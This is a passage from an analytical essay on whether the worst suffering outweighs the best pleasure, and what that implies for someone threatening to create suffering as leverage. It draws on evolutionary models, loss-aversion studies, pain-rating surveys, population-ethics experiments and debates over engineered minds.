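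The argument from stakes is least informative about the worst pains, which are the ones a threatener would want to use. Pain that leaves an animal unable to run doesn't help it, so there should be some limit on the pain of injuries it can survive. But if the animal is certain to die, its agony has no effect on how many descendants it leaves, so natural selection can't make that agony milder. The argument makes it likely that bad experiences can be stronger than good ones in evolved animals, but it doesn't establish how much stronger.

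### Why great pleasure is hard to produce

A simple argument for the ease claim is that damage is easier to detect than benefit. A cut or a burn happens in one place at one moment, so nerves there can detect it. Much of what helps an animal leave descendants, such as good health, a rich territory or reliable allies, builds up over months in ways that no single nerve could detect. Alice can therefore cause pain by damaging a small patch of skin, which is easier than Bob's task of arranging a good life.

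Pleasure can also have a local cause that is easy to produce, such as sugar on the tongue, which is as local as a burn on the paw. Tomasik's comparison of the components of suffering and happiness pairs the nerves that detect harmful heat and cold with receptors that respond to pleasant touch, smell and sight. The difference is that more sugar soon stops helping an animal, while more burning keeps hurting it.

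The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2020) offers an explanation in *Hedonic asymmetries*. He considers a designer who trains an agent through rewards and sometimes sets them wrongly. If the reward for a harmless action is too low, the agent avoids that action, which does little harm as long as such mistakes are rare and the agent has other ways to get what it needs. But if the reward for a useless action is too high, the agent repeatedly seeks out that action, so even a very rare mistake can come to dominate its behaviour.

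Suppose an animal can do a thousand different things. If ten harmless ones wrongly feel unpleasant, it loses only 1% of its options, but if one useless one wrongly feels wonderful, the animal may do it all day and starve. Over many generations, natural selection would remove animals with this weakness and leave those that get bored, become satiated, or dislike pleasures that seem meaningless. These traits make it harder to produce lasting bliss in an animal. There has been much less selection against unnecessary suffering, so there are fewer obstacles to causing agony.

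It is easy to design rewards that accidentally encourage harmful behavior. Len Schubert, whose comments the Reducing Suffering essay quotes, imagines a robot that learns only from pleasure. If it gets pleasure from looking after an injured leg, it will try to get injured. Rewarding it for narrowly avoiding injury would make it seek out danger. If it felt happier the safer it was, it might ignore an accidental injury. Pain avoids these problems because no animal seeks it out.

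Chronic illness provides some evidence for Christiano's argument. *Don’t overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* (2026), an essay on the welfare of wild animals, notes that internal parasites can cause long-lasting pain that the host can do nothing about, and that old animals can suffer from arthritis after they have had their young. No equally common accident leaves an animal extremely happy for years. An animal in constant pain can often still breed, but one in constant bliss would probably stop doing what it needs to survive. Drugs are the closest exception, but they often lead to addiction, which according to the essay causes more suffering than pleasure.

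Evolution also limits misplaced pain, since an animal that found eating painful would starve. Michelle Graham, a researcher at Wild Animal Initiative, noted in response to the economist Zach Groff's talk *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom* that an animal punished repeatedly may stop responding altogether. But an animal that has given up may still be in pain, and Alice's purposes don't require her animals to keep trying to escape.

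Of the arguments here, Christiano's bears most directly on threats, because it concerns how hard someone has to work to produce an experience. If he is right, part of the gap may also be temporary. He thinks the obstacles make very good experiences difficult, but not impossible, to create, because natural selection only had to close the loopholes that animals could find for themselves. People who understood brains better might find others. Bob could then produce happiness with less effort, and *k* would fall, unless the same knowledge made it just as much easier for Alice to cause suffering.

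### Ng's model and the mistake in it

Ng tried to settle the frequency claim with mathematics, starting from the number of young that die. An American lobster lays about 8,500 eggs at a spawning, but in a stable population only about one daughter of each mother survives to breed. Ng thought that most animals that die before mating probably experience more suffering than enjoyment. He then built a model to show that total suffering should generally exceed total enjoyment.

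In Ng's model, each animal either succeeds and enjoys it, or fails and suffers. Natural selection favours a large difference between enjoyment and suffering because the difference motivates the animal, but producing either feeling uses resources. Ng also assumes that suffering and enjoyment take the same resources to produce and that returns diminish, so doubling the resources less than doubles the feeling.

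Let *f*(*c*) be the amount of feeling that resources *c* produce. If *n* animals fail for each one that succeeds, and the body spends *a* on enjoyment after a success and *b* on suffering after a failure, natural selection should make

*f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*)

as large as possible while keeping the total cost, *a* + *nb*, fixed. Strengthening the suffering costs *n* times as much as strengthening the enjoyment, because *n* animals have to bear the expense. At the best allocation, an extra unit of resources must therefore produce *n* times as much feeling when it goes to suffering:

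*f*′(*b*) = *n f*′(*a*).

Since returns diminish, this means *b* is smaller than *a*, so each failure hurts less than each success pleases. Ng called this a kind of "God-made fairness" between species, because the more often a species' members fail, the milder their suffering is relative to the enjoyment of those that succeed.

Ng nevertheless concluded that total suffering from failures exceeds total enjoyment from successes, or *n f*(*b*) > *f*(*a*). He read this off a diagram, but it doesn't follow. *Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom* (Groff and Ng, 2019) corrects the mistake. For example, if feeling grows as the three-quarters power of resources, returns diminish as Ng required, but the enjoyment from one success is *n*³ times the suffering from one failure. With *n* failures for every success, total enjoyment is then *n*² times total suffering.

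The result depends on how quickly returns diminish. The table works it out for ten failures per success, using the same conditions.

| Feeling produced by resources *c* | Suffering of one failure as a share of the enjoyment of one success | Total suffering divided by total enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| *c*^(1/4) | 46% | 4.6 |
| *c*^(1/2) | 10% | 1 |
| *c*^(3/4) | 0.1% | 0.01 |

If *f* is a square root, suffering and enjoyment balance exactly. Groff and Ng show that suffering must exceed enjoyment if the square of *f* also has diminishing returns, but nobody knows whether it does. They also try a logarithmic function, because people's perception of many stimuli is roughly logarithmic, and find that the balance can still go either way. With this function, the balance shifts towards suffering in animals that have more resources to devote to feelings, which might mean that it also does so in more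 intensely conscious animals. In his talk, Groff warned against drawing strong conclusions from this.

The correction doesn't change Ng's original observation about lobsters and other animals that have many young. But the model also suggests that those deaths might be less terrible than they look, because suffering should become milder as it becomes more likely. *Don't overupdate on evolutionary cost-balancing arguments* calls this plausible for adult mayflies, which live for a day or two and have little use for an intact leg. It is much less plausible for sea turtles. Most hatchlings die, but a survivor may need its limbs for another fifty to eighty years, and all breeding turtles descend from survivors. Hunger is another exception, because an animal that got used to constant hunger would stop looking for food.

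The model also has more basic problems. Graham pointed out that natural selection can rarely optimise one trait by itself, since animals inherit awkward designs from their ancestors, as humans did with their backbones. In comments under Groff's 2019 post on the paper, Tomasik said he gave such theoretical arguments relatively little weight, and Groff agreed. Tomasik would rather watch how animals live and judge from what they seem to feel.

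The model also can't provide evidence about *k*, because it assumes that suffering and pleasure take equal resources to produce. Ng thought suffering might take slightly more. Animals try harder to avoid losses than to make gains, which Groff and Ng explain by the greater danger of losses in the wild, where losing a meal is more likely to lead to starvation than an extra meal is to save a life. That behavior therefore doesn't show that suffering takes fewer resources to produce. The resources in the model are also the animal's own, whereas Alice pays for cages and feed.

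The model even seems to contradict the intensity claim, since it implies that when failures are common, each failure hurts less than each success pleases. But it gives the opposite result for rare disasters if it is applied to single events instead of whole lives, which Ng did not do. If an animal escapes ten times for each time it gets badly burned, *n* is 1/10, and with the square-root function a burn should hurt ten times as much as an escape pleases. The body can tolerate very intense pain if it is rare, but a threatener can inflict that pain as often as she likes, including more often than it occurred in the conditions under which it evolved.

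The frequency claim matters to a threatener mainly if she plans to breed animals and leave them alone. Alice could stock a lake with fish that lay thousands of eggs and spend almost nothing on cruelty. Whether this threatens Bob depends on what he believes about the lives of fish and how he weighs them. Tomasik thinks that pleasure in some animals can't make up for unbearable suffering in others, so he would consider the lake a harm even if most of the fish were content. Someone who shares Groff's uncertainty about the balance of pleasure and suffering would have little reason to pay Alice.

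## What measurements say about the worst pain and the best pleasure

The evolutionary arguments suggest that the worst pain is stronger than the best pleasure, but they don't show how much stronger. Psychologists, economists and doctors have produced many related ratios, but nearly all of them compare something else, such as two sums of money, two kinds of pain or two groups of people. Most of these ratios lie between 1 and 5, which would seem small for a comparison that involves torture.

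Alice's leverage depends on Bob's exchange rate, which is how many hours of the best life he thinks it would take to make up for one hour of the worst mistreatment. This rate depends on how intense the two experiences are and on whether Bob gives suffering more moral weight than equally intense happiness. Alice can profit from either. If people in a survey want three happy lives for every miserable one, some or all of the difference may be moral weight, so the survey doesn't show that misery is three times as intense as happiness.

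### Bad events and lost money

In 2001 the psychologist Roy Baumeister and colleagues published *Bad Is Stronger Than Good*, a review of research on many subjects. Shriver lists some of its findings in *The Asymmetrical Contributions of Pleasure and Pain To Animal Welfare*. Unpleasant interactions between partners are much better predictors of whether a marriage succeeds than pleasant ones. Bad environments strongly affect how children develop, while good ones have very little effect. People spend more time thinking about bad events than good ones.

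Since the review combines studies with different subjects and measures, it gives no overall ratio. It also mostly compares effects on behaviour, attention and health, which may differ from how intense an event feels. A burglary, for example, can occupy someone for a month partly because they have locks to change and forms to fill in. *Valence Asymmetry in Cognition* (2026) reports that bad things are widely observed to take more mental effort to process, but that the explanation is disputed.

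A study by the psychologist Randy Larsen, which Shriver also describes, comes closer to measuring feelings. Participants recorded their moods and the day's events for 56 days, and raters judged how good or bad each event would be for an average person. On days with similar numbers of good and bad events, participants reported significantly more bad feeling than good. From results like this, Larsen and a co-author estimated that bad feelings affect well-being about 3.14 times as strongly as good ones.

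That figure depends on how the raters scored the events. If they underestimated how bad the bad events were, the participants would seem to overreact even if their feelings were in proportion to the events. Shriver raises a similar objection, which he credits to the philosopher James Griffin, that what we took for three units of good feeling may have been only one. The study also covers ordinary days, and the ratio might be very different for torture.

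Other well-known ratios count how often people feel good or bad. According to studies that Shriver cites, lasting marriages need about five times as much positive feeling as negative, and successful business teams about 2.9 times as much. Critics have since attacked the mathematics behind the second figure. Even if both figures were right, they would describe good marriages and teams, not how intense the feelings are. A couple could have five pleasant evenings for every quarrel, with none as intense as the quarrel.

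Economists have much more data on money. Loss aversion is the tendency to give a loss more weight than an equal gain. Someone with a loss-aversion coefficient of 2 will risk losing $100 on a coin toss only if they could win more than $200. *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) collected 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, with a 95% probability that the true value lies between 1.820 and 2.102.

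Most other estimates are lower, according to a comparison in Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024). Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who made loss aversion famous, estimated a coefficient of 2.25 in 1992. A later meta-analysis of 33 studies of how consumers choose brands found 1.49 or 1.73, depending on the model, and one of 17 studies of gambles found 1.31. When researchers put Kahneman and Tversky's original questions to people in 19 countries, most of the results replicated, but those questions test which gamble people prefer and don't estimate the coefficient.

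People also differ widely around this average. *Looming Large or Seeming Small?* (Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues, 2025) measured loss aversion in three representative surveys of Americans, with real money at stake, and found that a large proportion of people give more weight to gains than to losses.

The advantage of money is that losses and gains come in the same units, so nobody has to decide how much pleasure equals a given pain. But it is a poor guide to extreme pain, because the sums in these experiments are usually small and people can put the loss out of their minds. They might also avoid a loss out of caution, without expecting it to feel twice as bad as the gain would feel good. A coefficient of 2 for a $100 bet is therefore almost no evidence of how the pain of being burned compares with the pleasure of falling in love.

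### What people will accept in exchange for pain

Some experiments make people trade actual discomfort for something they want. *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?* (2024) describes some earlier work on humans and animals. People will put up with cold for money, and they weigh sweetness against sourness. Animals will tolerate more extreme temperatures to get tastier food. Researchers have suggested that pleasure and pain act as a common currency that lets people settle such conflicts.

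According to the paper, the animal evidence is inconclusive even on whether animals feel pleasure and pain. The experiments also involve mild discomforts and rewards. An animal that crosses a cold room for good food shows that it prefers the food to avoiding that much cold. Testing the extremes this way would mean lowering the temperature until no food could get the animal to cross, then doing the same with the greatest pleasure it could feel.

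Pain News Network's *How Much Is Your Pain Worth?* describes a recent study by the economist Carlos Alós-Ferrer and colleagues that measured pain by how much money people wanted in return for accepting it. Every participant would accept the pain for enough money. People named different prices for the same pain, but the prices distinguished levels of pain more clearly than the usual scale from 1 to 10 and made it easier to compare people.

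This is close to what Alice wants to know, since she will be asking Bob for money. But people who volunteer for an experiment expect the pain to be brief and safe, so it doesn't follow that everyone has a price for torture. A price alone also doesn't measure pleasure. If someone asks for $50 to bear painful heat, we still need to know how much happiness they could buy with $50, which depends on how rich they are.

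Health economists ask about much worse conditions, including illnesses that some people consider worse than death. In the time trade-off method, a year in full health counts as 1 and being dead counts as 0. In a common version for illnesses considered worse than death, people compare ten healthy years followed by ten years with the illness to a shorter life in full health. If someone finds five healthy years just as good as the longer life, they have given up five healthy years to avoid ten years of illness, so each year of illness counts as −0.5.

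If someone would rather die immediately than live the first life, their answer is scored as −1, the lowest value this version allows. Ten years of any illness can therefore never outweigh more than ten years of good health, even if the person thinks it would take a thousand healthy years to make up for them. Negative values are evidence that people think some lives are worse than none, but they don't measure how much worse the worst ones are. The top of the scale is full health, which isn't the greatest possible pleasure either.

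### Why ratings fail at the extremes

Cluster headache causes attacks of severe pain on one side of the head, usually around the eye. An attack lasts from 15 minutes to three hours, and some people have eight a day. According to *Non‐Invasive Vagus Nerve Stimulation in Cluster Headache*, a guideline for doctors, the condition leads 55% of patients to consider suicide.

*Cluster headache is one of the most intensely painful human conditions* (2021) reports an online survey in which 1,604 patients rated their attacks, and other painful conditions they had experienced, from 0 to 10. The attacks averaged 9.7, compared with 7.2 for labour, 7.0 for pancreatitis and 6.9 for kidney stones. Because the same people rated both kinds of pain, a general tendency to give high ratings can't explain these differences. However, they volunteered for a survey about cluster headache, and may have been comparing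 a recent attack with a birth many years earlier.

Taken literally, these averages make a cluster headache about a third worse than labour. The real difference is probably larger, given how many patients consider suicide. Of the patients surveyed, 72% rated their attacks a 10, so they had no way to report anything worse. Ratings for the same condition also vary between groups. In *Cluster Headache in Kuwait*, 46 hospital patients gave ratings from 7 to 10, with a median of 8.5.

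*Logarithmic Scales of Pleasure and Pain* (Gómez-Emilsson, 2019) proposed that pleasure and pain scales are logarithmic, so each extra point multiplies the intensity instead of adding a fixed amount. If one point meant a doubling, a pain of 10 would be eight times as intense as a pain of 7. *The heavy-tailed valence hypothesis* (Gómez-Emilsson and Percy, 2023) tested the related idea that the most intense pains and pleasures are at least a hundred times as intense as the mildest, and common enough to matter.

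Respondents to a survey on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, recalled their most painful and most pleasurable experiences and rated them from 0 to 10. They also said how many times worse their most painful experience was than the second most painful, and answered the same question about pleasure. Removing likely bots left 97 responses, and after further exclusions the median ratio was 2 for both pain and pleasure.

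These answers don't fit the ratings. The median rating was 9.6 for the worst pain and 8.0 for the second worst, which would make the worst only 1.2 times as intense. For both pain and pleasure, more than 85% of respondents described a larger difference than their ratings implied. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy suggest that people use most of the scale evenly but compress extreme experiences into the last point or two, so the gap between 9 and 10 might represent a tenfold difference in intensity or more.

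They also argue that if the worst pain is twice as bad as the second worst, it takes only a few more such steps to reach a hundredfold range. Seven doublings would be enough. But the gap at the top may be unusually large, and the survey doesn't show that each step down is also a doubling. Their second argument comes from simulations, in which a distribution with many extreme experiences matched the answers better than a normal distribution. They first rescaled each set of ratios to run from 0 to 1, so the comparison tests only the shape of the answers. The sample was small, and people may say "twice as bad" when they mean "much worse".

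The median rating for the most intense experience was 9.6 for both pain and pleasure. The scale would produce similar ratings even if the two differed greatly in intensity, because respondents rated pain against the highest possible pain and pleasure against the highest possible pleasure. Suppose a pinprick and a pleasant smell are equally intense, the worst pain is a thousand times as intense as the pinprick, and the best pleasure is a hundred times as intense as the smell. The worst pain is then ten times as intense as the best pleasure, but both score 10.

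A few answers offer weak evidence that pain reaches greater extremes than pleasure. Five people said that their worst pain was at least a hundred times as bad as their second worst, while one gave a similar answer about pleasure. The paper's text assigns the larger count to pleasure, but its sample sizes show that it belongs to pain. Gómez-Emilsson and Percy excluded all six answers as too likely to be figures of speech.

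The same difficulty affects claims about how quickly pain gets worse. *The observation that the aversiveness of pain escalates super-linearly with [pain] intensity*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, concerns the idea that going from 8 to 9 on a pain scale is worse than going from 3 to 4. A critic argued that people may space the numbers unevenly, in which case the acceleration comes from the scale. Its defenders replied that the two sides meant different things by "intensity".

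Gómez-Emilsson and Percy describe a thought experiment that doesn't use a scale. An experimenter adds pain in tiny amounts to someone who starts out feeling neither pain nor pleasure, and counts a step each time the person notices a difference. The count stops when the person loses consciousness or no longer notices any increase. The experimenter then does the same with pleasure. If the pain took 500 steps and the pleasure took 100, the range of pain would in one sense be five times as large. Nobody could run this experiment, and even if they could, one noticeable step of pain might matter more or less than one step of pleasure.

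### How much happiness people want in return for suffering

The most direct way to learn Bob's exchange rate is to ask him. Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people. Some were extremely happy, with feelings like falling in love, and the rest were extremely unhappy, with feelings like being tortured. Participants were asked what percentage would have to be happy for the world to be better than no world at all. The 474 people in the final sample answered about 75% on average, or three happy people for each unhappy one. They gave almost the same answer when everyone in the world spent part of their time in each state.

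This could mean that people think torture is more intense than love, or that they give suffering extra moral weight. Caviola and colleagues tried to separate these explanations in another study by telling 278 participants that the happiness and suffering were mild and exactly equal in intensity, and that the people in the imaginary world would consider an hour of one to cancel out an hour of the other. Participants still wanted about 61% happiness, a ratio of roughly 1.5 to 1, but the most common answer was 51%, which treats happiness and suffering as equal.

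If people also give suffering 1.5 times as much weight at the extremes, the remaining factor of 2 in the first study would come from intensity. This is the closest these data come to an estimate of how much more intense people believe the worst pain to be than the best pleasure. It's a weak estimate, since people may give torture much more extra weight than they give a mild headache.

A third study gives a stronger reason for doubt. Caviola and colleagues showed 356 people a scale from −100, the worst suffering imaginable, to +100, the best bliss imaginable, with very mild feelings at −1 and +1. They varied whether the happy and unhappy people felt mild or extreme emotions. The table compares the average answers with those given by adding up the numbers on the scale, counting mild as 1 and extreme as 100.

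| Happy people feel | Unhappy people feel | Happy people wanted per unhappy person | Number needed to break even on the scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme happiness | Extreme suffering | 2.6 | 1 |
| Mild happiness | Extreme suffering | 4.5 | 100 |
| Extreme happiness | Mild suffering | 1.6 | 0.01 |
| Mild happiness | Mild suffering | 1.8 | 1 |

Changing the happiness from extreme to mild less than doubled the number of happy people that participants wanted, when it should have made a hundredfold difference. On average, they thought a world would be worth creating if 82% of its people felt slightly better than neutral and 18% suffered extremely. They also thought a world where most people felt extreme bliss might not be worth having if 40% were very slightly unhappy. People clearly can't be working out these answers from how intense the feelings are, so dividing one answer by another is unlikely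 to recover the intensity.

The answers also change with the question. When Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people how much better or worse a world would be with one more person in it, participants judged that an extremely happy person would improve it as much as an extremely unhappy person would worsen it. In a pilot, the same team asked participants how many happy people a new world with 10 suffering people would need before they would press a button to create it. The median answer was 100 happy people for each suffering person.

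Caviola and colleagues describe an earlier pilot with even more extreme answers. The psychologists Paul Rozin and Edward Royzman asked 14 people whether they would press a button that gave one person a minute of intense pain and another person ten minutes of similarly intense pleasure. Everyone refused, and nobody said less than 800 minutes of pleasure would change their mind. When the pleasure went to many people for a minute each, all but one participant said no number of people would be enough.

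The sample was tiny, and pressing the button means hurting someone, which many people would refuse to do even if they thought the result was better overall. Bob's situation is different because Alice would be doing the hurting. He has to decide how much stopping her is worth to him, and his answer might be closer to 3 than to 800.

Few people can compare the worst pain with the best pleasure from experience. In their first study, Caviola and colleagues asked participants whether they would relive the worst day of their lives in order to relive the happiest. Those who were less willing asked for more happiness in the study's imaginary world, but the correlation was only 0.11. Even people who have felt extreme pain may not remember it accurately. Tomasik says he often can't recall how awful his own worst suffering felt.

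The same person may also answer differently at different times. Someone might agree to an hour of torture for years of bliss, then give up all the bliss to make the torture stop. Tomasik sides with the person during the torture, and so thinks nothing can make up for the worst suffering. He says we obviously shouldn't press a button that would create one tortured mind and two blissful ones, all with feelings of roughly equal strength. The philosopher Toby Ord objects that we should judge how bad something is for people by how much they suffer from it, without adding our own tastes. Tomasik admits that extreme pleasure creates the same problem in reverse, since someone in bliss might accept any amount of later suffering to keep it going.

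How much Alice can extort depends on what her target believes, even if the target is wrong, so she can exploit this disagreement without resolving it. She can also choose her targets, so the average matters less to her than the people with the highest ratios. If half the participants in a survey wanted 50% of people to be happy and the other half wanted 99%, the average would be 74.5%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. But Alice would threaten the second half, who want 99 happy people for each unhappy one.

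### What brain research adds

Shriver uses neuroscience to argue that pain and pleasure are different kinds of experience, and that we therefore can't assume they matter equally. Pain involves at least two pathways in the brain. One represents the pain's location, type and intensity, and the other determines how much it bothers someone. People who take morphine often say they can still feel the pain but that it bothers them less. Damage to parts of two brain regions, the anterior cingulate cortex and the insula, can have a similar effect.

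Animal experiments also support this. When researchers injected rats with a chemical that excites the anterior cingulate cortex, the rats began to avoid the place where they were, although nothing painful had happened there. A chemical that inhibits this region made rats stop avoiding places where researchers had hurt them.

Shriver thinks that nobody can suffer without wanting the suffering to stop, but that pleasure is less closely tied to desire, since each can occur without the other. In one study, people chose solutions containing traces of morphine over salt water, although they reported no extra pleasure. Rats with damage to the brain's motivational system still made the faces that rats make when they enjoy sugar, but no longer tried to get it. Rats given amphetamines pressed a lever frantically for sugar pellets, but seemed to enjoy them no more than before.

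Part of this difference may come from how he defines suffering. He counts pain as suffering only if it is unpleasant, and he takes wanting it to stop to be part of its unpleasantness, but he doesn't define pleasure in terms of wanting it to continue. The rat experiments can't easily test the claim, because researchers tell that a rat finds something unpleasant mainly by seeing it avoid that thing. They would struggle to recognise a rat that suffered without trying to escape. Shriver concedes that later results could undermine his suggestion.

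Even if he is right, the argument doesn't give a ratio, because two experiences can work differently in the brain and still be equally intense. The research he cites may be better evidence of how easy each is to produce. It found several small areas of the brain where stimulation increases pleasure, which gives some support to Christiano's view that people who understood brains could get around the obstacles to great happiness. But in the rat experiments, stimulating one small region can also produce something the animal wants to escape, so the same knowledge would help Alice.

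### The range of ratios for evolved minds

None of the numbers below directly measures how the worst pain compares in intensity with the best pleasure.

| Result | Ratio | What it compares |
|---|---|---|
| Loss aversion | 1.3 to 2.3 | The weight of losing money and of winning the same amount |
| Cluster headache and labour | 1.3 | Two pains, on a scale that stops at 10 |
| Most and second most intense experience | 2 | Two pains, or two pleasures |
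| Bad and good moods | 3.1 | Their effect on well-being on ordinary days |
| Torture and falling in love | 3 | Numbers of people, which mixes intensity with moral weight |
| Equally intense mild feelings | 1.5 | Moral weight alone |
| Pressing a button to create a new world | 100 | Willingness to act, which also mixes intensity with moral weight |
| Pressing a button that hurts someone | 800 or more | Willingness to cause pain so that someone else can have pleasure |

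Only three rows involve, or could plausibly involve, both extreme pain and extreme or intense pleasure, and all three depend on people's moral views. The data are compatible with the worst pain and the best pleasure being equally intense, but also with the pain being ten or a hundred times as intense, because the scales would not show such a difference and very few people have felt both extremes. The factor of 2 from Caviola and colleagues' studies is a guess at what people believe about intensity, and participants' other answers give little reason to trust it.

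The range for Bob's exchange rate is somewhat clearer. Average answers are between about 1 and 5 in most of the surveys and reach 100 when the question involves creating a new world, but some people say no amount of happiness would be enough. If Bob is typical of the first survey, would otherwise spend his money on making people happy, and could do so as cheaply as Alice could make them suffer, then *k* is about 3. If he thinks no happiness can make up for torture, *k* has no upper limit, unless he could use the money to prevent torture somewhere else.

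## Whether engineered minds would keep the asymmetry

If pain is stronger than pleasure, or easier to cause, only because of how animals evolved, then designed minds might not share the difference. People may someday be able to build a machine that only suffers. They could then presumably also build one that only feels pleasure, and it isn't obvious that the suffering machine would cost less to run.

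### Shulman's case for equal efficiency

Shulman's *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?* considers the most pleasure or pain a civilisation could produce with its energy. All life on Earth uses far less energy than the Sun gives off, and animals' nervous systems use only part of what life uses. Very efficient computers could run copies of those nervous systems on much less energy. Engineers could then strip the software down to the features that produce pleasure or pain, creating hedonium or dolorium.

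Shulman writes *H* for the units of pleasure (hedons) that hedonium produces per joule, and *D* for the units of pain (dolors) that dolorium produces per joule. The total pleasure in a colonised galaxy, minus the total pain, is then roughly

(energy spent on hedonium × *H*) − (energy spent on dolorium × *D*).

He expects *H* and *D* to be equal because pleasure and pain seem to need the same kind of machinery. If an experience counts as pain only when a mind can reflect on it, remember it and act on it, the same is presumably true of pleasure. The evolutionary argument from stakes explains how strong each feeling needs to be to guide an animal, so it doesn't apply to a device built to feel one thing as strongly as possible.

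Mathison's (2018) philosophy thesis on what makes lives go badly, *Asymmetries and Ill-Being*, gives some support to the idea that engineered minds might not keep the asymmetry. Mathison believes that people can suffer much more intensely than they can enjoy themselves, but treats this as a human limitation that other beings might not share.

If *H* equals *D*, Bob thinks hedonium is worth making, and he gives a unit of pleasure the same weight as a unit of pain, then *k* is 1 and Nash's model gives Alice nothing. Each of these conditions might be false.

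### Whether good states need more order

The writer Gwern objected in the comments that far more physical states are deadly than healthy, so there is no reason to expect pleasant and painful mental states to be equally common. If pain goes with disorder and pleasure with order, pleasure should take more work to create and maintain. Gwern added that this argument came from thermodynamics and didn't depend on evolution.

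Shulman replied that the asymmetry does depend on evolution. A healthy body is more orderly than an injured one, and animals evolved to feel pain when something goes wrong, so in animals pain goes with disorder. (His comment links pain to "lower-entropy states", meaning more orderly ones, which must be a slip.) But he saw no need for engineers to copy this link, or the nerves that make it so easy to hurt an animal by damaging a small patch of skin.

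Shulman seems to be right about this. An injured leg is disordered, but the parts of the brain that make it hurt have to be working properly. Most ways of scrambling a brain would probably leave it feeling nothing, just as most ways of scrambling a computer leave it unable to run anything. If so, dolorium would have to be arranged as carefully as hedonium.

### What counts as a unit

Knutsson (2017) doubts that the claim *H* = *D* means anything definite. He asks whether fear or pride is more energy-efficient. Nobody can answer without first deciding what counts as one unit of each, and he thinks pleasure and pain have the same problem.

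One proposal is to count noticeable steps of pain, as in Gómez-Emilsson and Percy's thought experiment. Knutsson points out that such a step isn't precisely defined even for humans, and is much less clear for a fish or for hardware that nobody has invented. A machine might also pass through an enormous number of these steps without seeming to suffer especially badly.

Shulman thinks the symmetry holds if we measure pleasure and pain by the choices people make or the number of neurons involved. Knutsson replies that we can't compare the neurons needed for equal amounts of pleasure and pain until we know which amounts are equal. He also doesn't see how the choices of existing people and animals could show that future hardware will produce pleasure and pain equally efficiently.

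These are strong objections to *H* = *D* as a factual claim, but they matter less for *k*, because Bob only has to decide how many kilowatt-hours of hedonium would make up for one kilowatt-hour of dolorium. He can do that without counting hedons. If his answer is three, and hedonium is the best thing he could make with his energy, *k* is 3. Even if he thinks the two can't be compared, Alice can demand a specific amount and see whether he hands it over.

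### Whether pain would be easier to design

Shulman compares only the energy that finished hardware uses. Knutsson remarks that hardware for pain might be cheaper to create, but this matters mostly for small projects. Suppose designing a machine for pain costs $1 million, designing one for pleasure costs $10 million, and each then produces one unit per dollar. Someone with $11 million could produce ten million units of pain but only one million units of pleasure. With $110 million, they could produce 109 million units of pain or 100 million of pleasure. If Bob already owns a design for pleasure, he pays only to run it, while Alice still has to pay for a pain design.

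An experiment on language models offers a hint about whether harm would be any easier to design than value. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Wellbeing* (2026) searched for text and images that models would choose over alternatives, which it calls euphorics. To make an image, the researchers started with a 256-by-256-pixel square and repeatedly adjusted it toward what the model preferred. Reversing the procedure produced dysphorics, which models try to avoid. The search used only the models' choices, but the euphorics also changed how models described their own state and how positive their responses were.

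If conscious machines worked the same way, anyone who had paid for a design for pleasure could get a design for pain at almost no extra cost. That would remove most of the gap in design costs, but research intended to make machines happy could then also help Alice. The researchers advise against work on minimising wellbeing unless the community strongly supports it.

This is weak evidence about hedonium. The researchers don't claim that the models feel anything, and they don't compare how far the two kinds of input move a model from neutral. Two of the study's measures of wellbeing are supposed to track the same thing but agree only moderately, with an average correlation of 0.47 across 42 models, according to *Do bots feel bad?* (2026), a critical review of such evidence.

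### Whether equality is a reasonable starting point

In his reply for the Center for Reducing Suffering, Vinding complains that Shulman assumes symmetry without justifying it. This is slightly unfair, since Shulman does say that pleasure and pain need similar connections to memory and decision-making. But pleasure and pain could need similar connections and still use different amounts of energy.

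Philosophers have had much the same argument about value. Mathison quotes G. E. Moore, who wrote in 1903 that ethics would be simpler if pain were exactly as bad as pleasure is good, but that we have no reason to assume this symmetry. Travis Timmerman thinks symmetry should be the default until someone argues for a particular asymmetry and works out what it implies. He counts continuity and unity as virtues in a theory of value, though he allows that the default for welfare might be different.

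A preference for tidy theories has less force when the question is about engineering. Heating a room by ten degrees and cooling it by ten degrees are opposites, but they don't necessarily use the same amount of electricity. *H* = *D* is a sensible first guess for someone who knows nothing about the machinery, but the true ratio of *H* to *D* could be far from 1 in either direction.

That uncertainty is worse for Bob than it looks. Suppose *D* is equally likely to be ten times *H* or a tenth of *H*. In the first case, Alice can make very profitable threats. In the second, she has little to gain from threats, so she makes none. Hedonium also takes Bob few resources to make in the second case, but that doesn't protect him in the first.

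Vinding also argues that intense suffering might stay useful. It seems to have helped animals survive, so future minds that compete with each other might also be motivated by it, especially if someone designs them to be as driven as possible. This could greatly increase future suffering, but it has less effect on *k*, because dolorium doesn't have to compete at anything. Suffering's usefulness would matter to Alice mainly if she could copy a design that somebody else had already made for work.

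Highly motivated minds also may not need to suffer. Their designers could in principle replace punishments with smaller rewards, as with Tomasik's simple learning programs. But if strong feelings use up resources, as Ng argues, designers would have a reason not to, since a worker that is always blissful might use more energy than one that feels neutral most of the time.

### When the target wants more than pleasure

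Unlike the utilitarians Shulman was addressing, most people also value things like love, knowledge and freedom, which a warehouse full of blissful computer chips wouldn't contain. Many of these people would still be horrified by a warehouse full of chips in agony. If Bob is one of them, it doesn't help him that hedonium is as efficient as dolorium, because he doesn't want hedonium.

Chi (2024), in *Complexity of value but not disvalue implies more focus on s-risk*, argues that people who think the best things are complex and extreme pain is simple should worry more about s-risks (risks of suffering on a vast scale), because good would then probably take more energy to produce than bad. Lukas Gloor's *AI alignment researchers may have a comparative advantage* argues that a terrible world can hold a great many suffering minds because it can be repetitive and lonely and offer no choices, while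 a world that most people would call good has to give each mind more room.

*Hedonium*, an entry on the EA Forum discussion site, mentions "utilitronium" as a term for matter arranged to produce whatever someone ultimately values. Bob's utilitronium might look like a city full of people who know each other. Suppose a mind in torment needs one unit of computing, and a life as good as the torment is bad needs fifty, because it takes companions, memories and a world to explore. Then *k* is 50, even though *H* still equals *D*.

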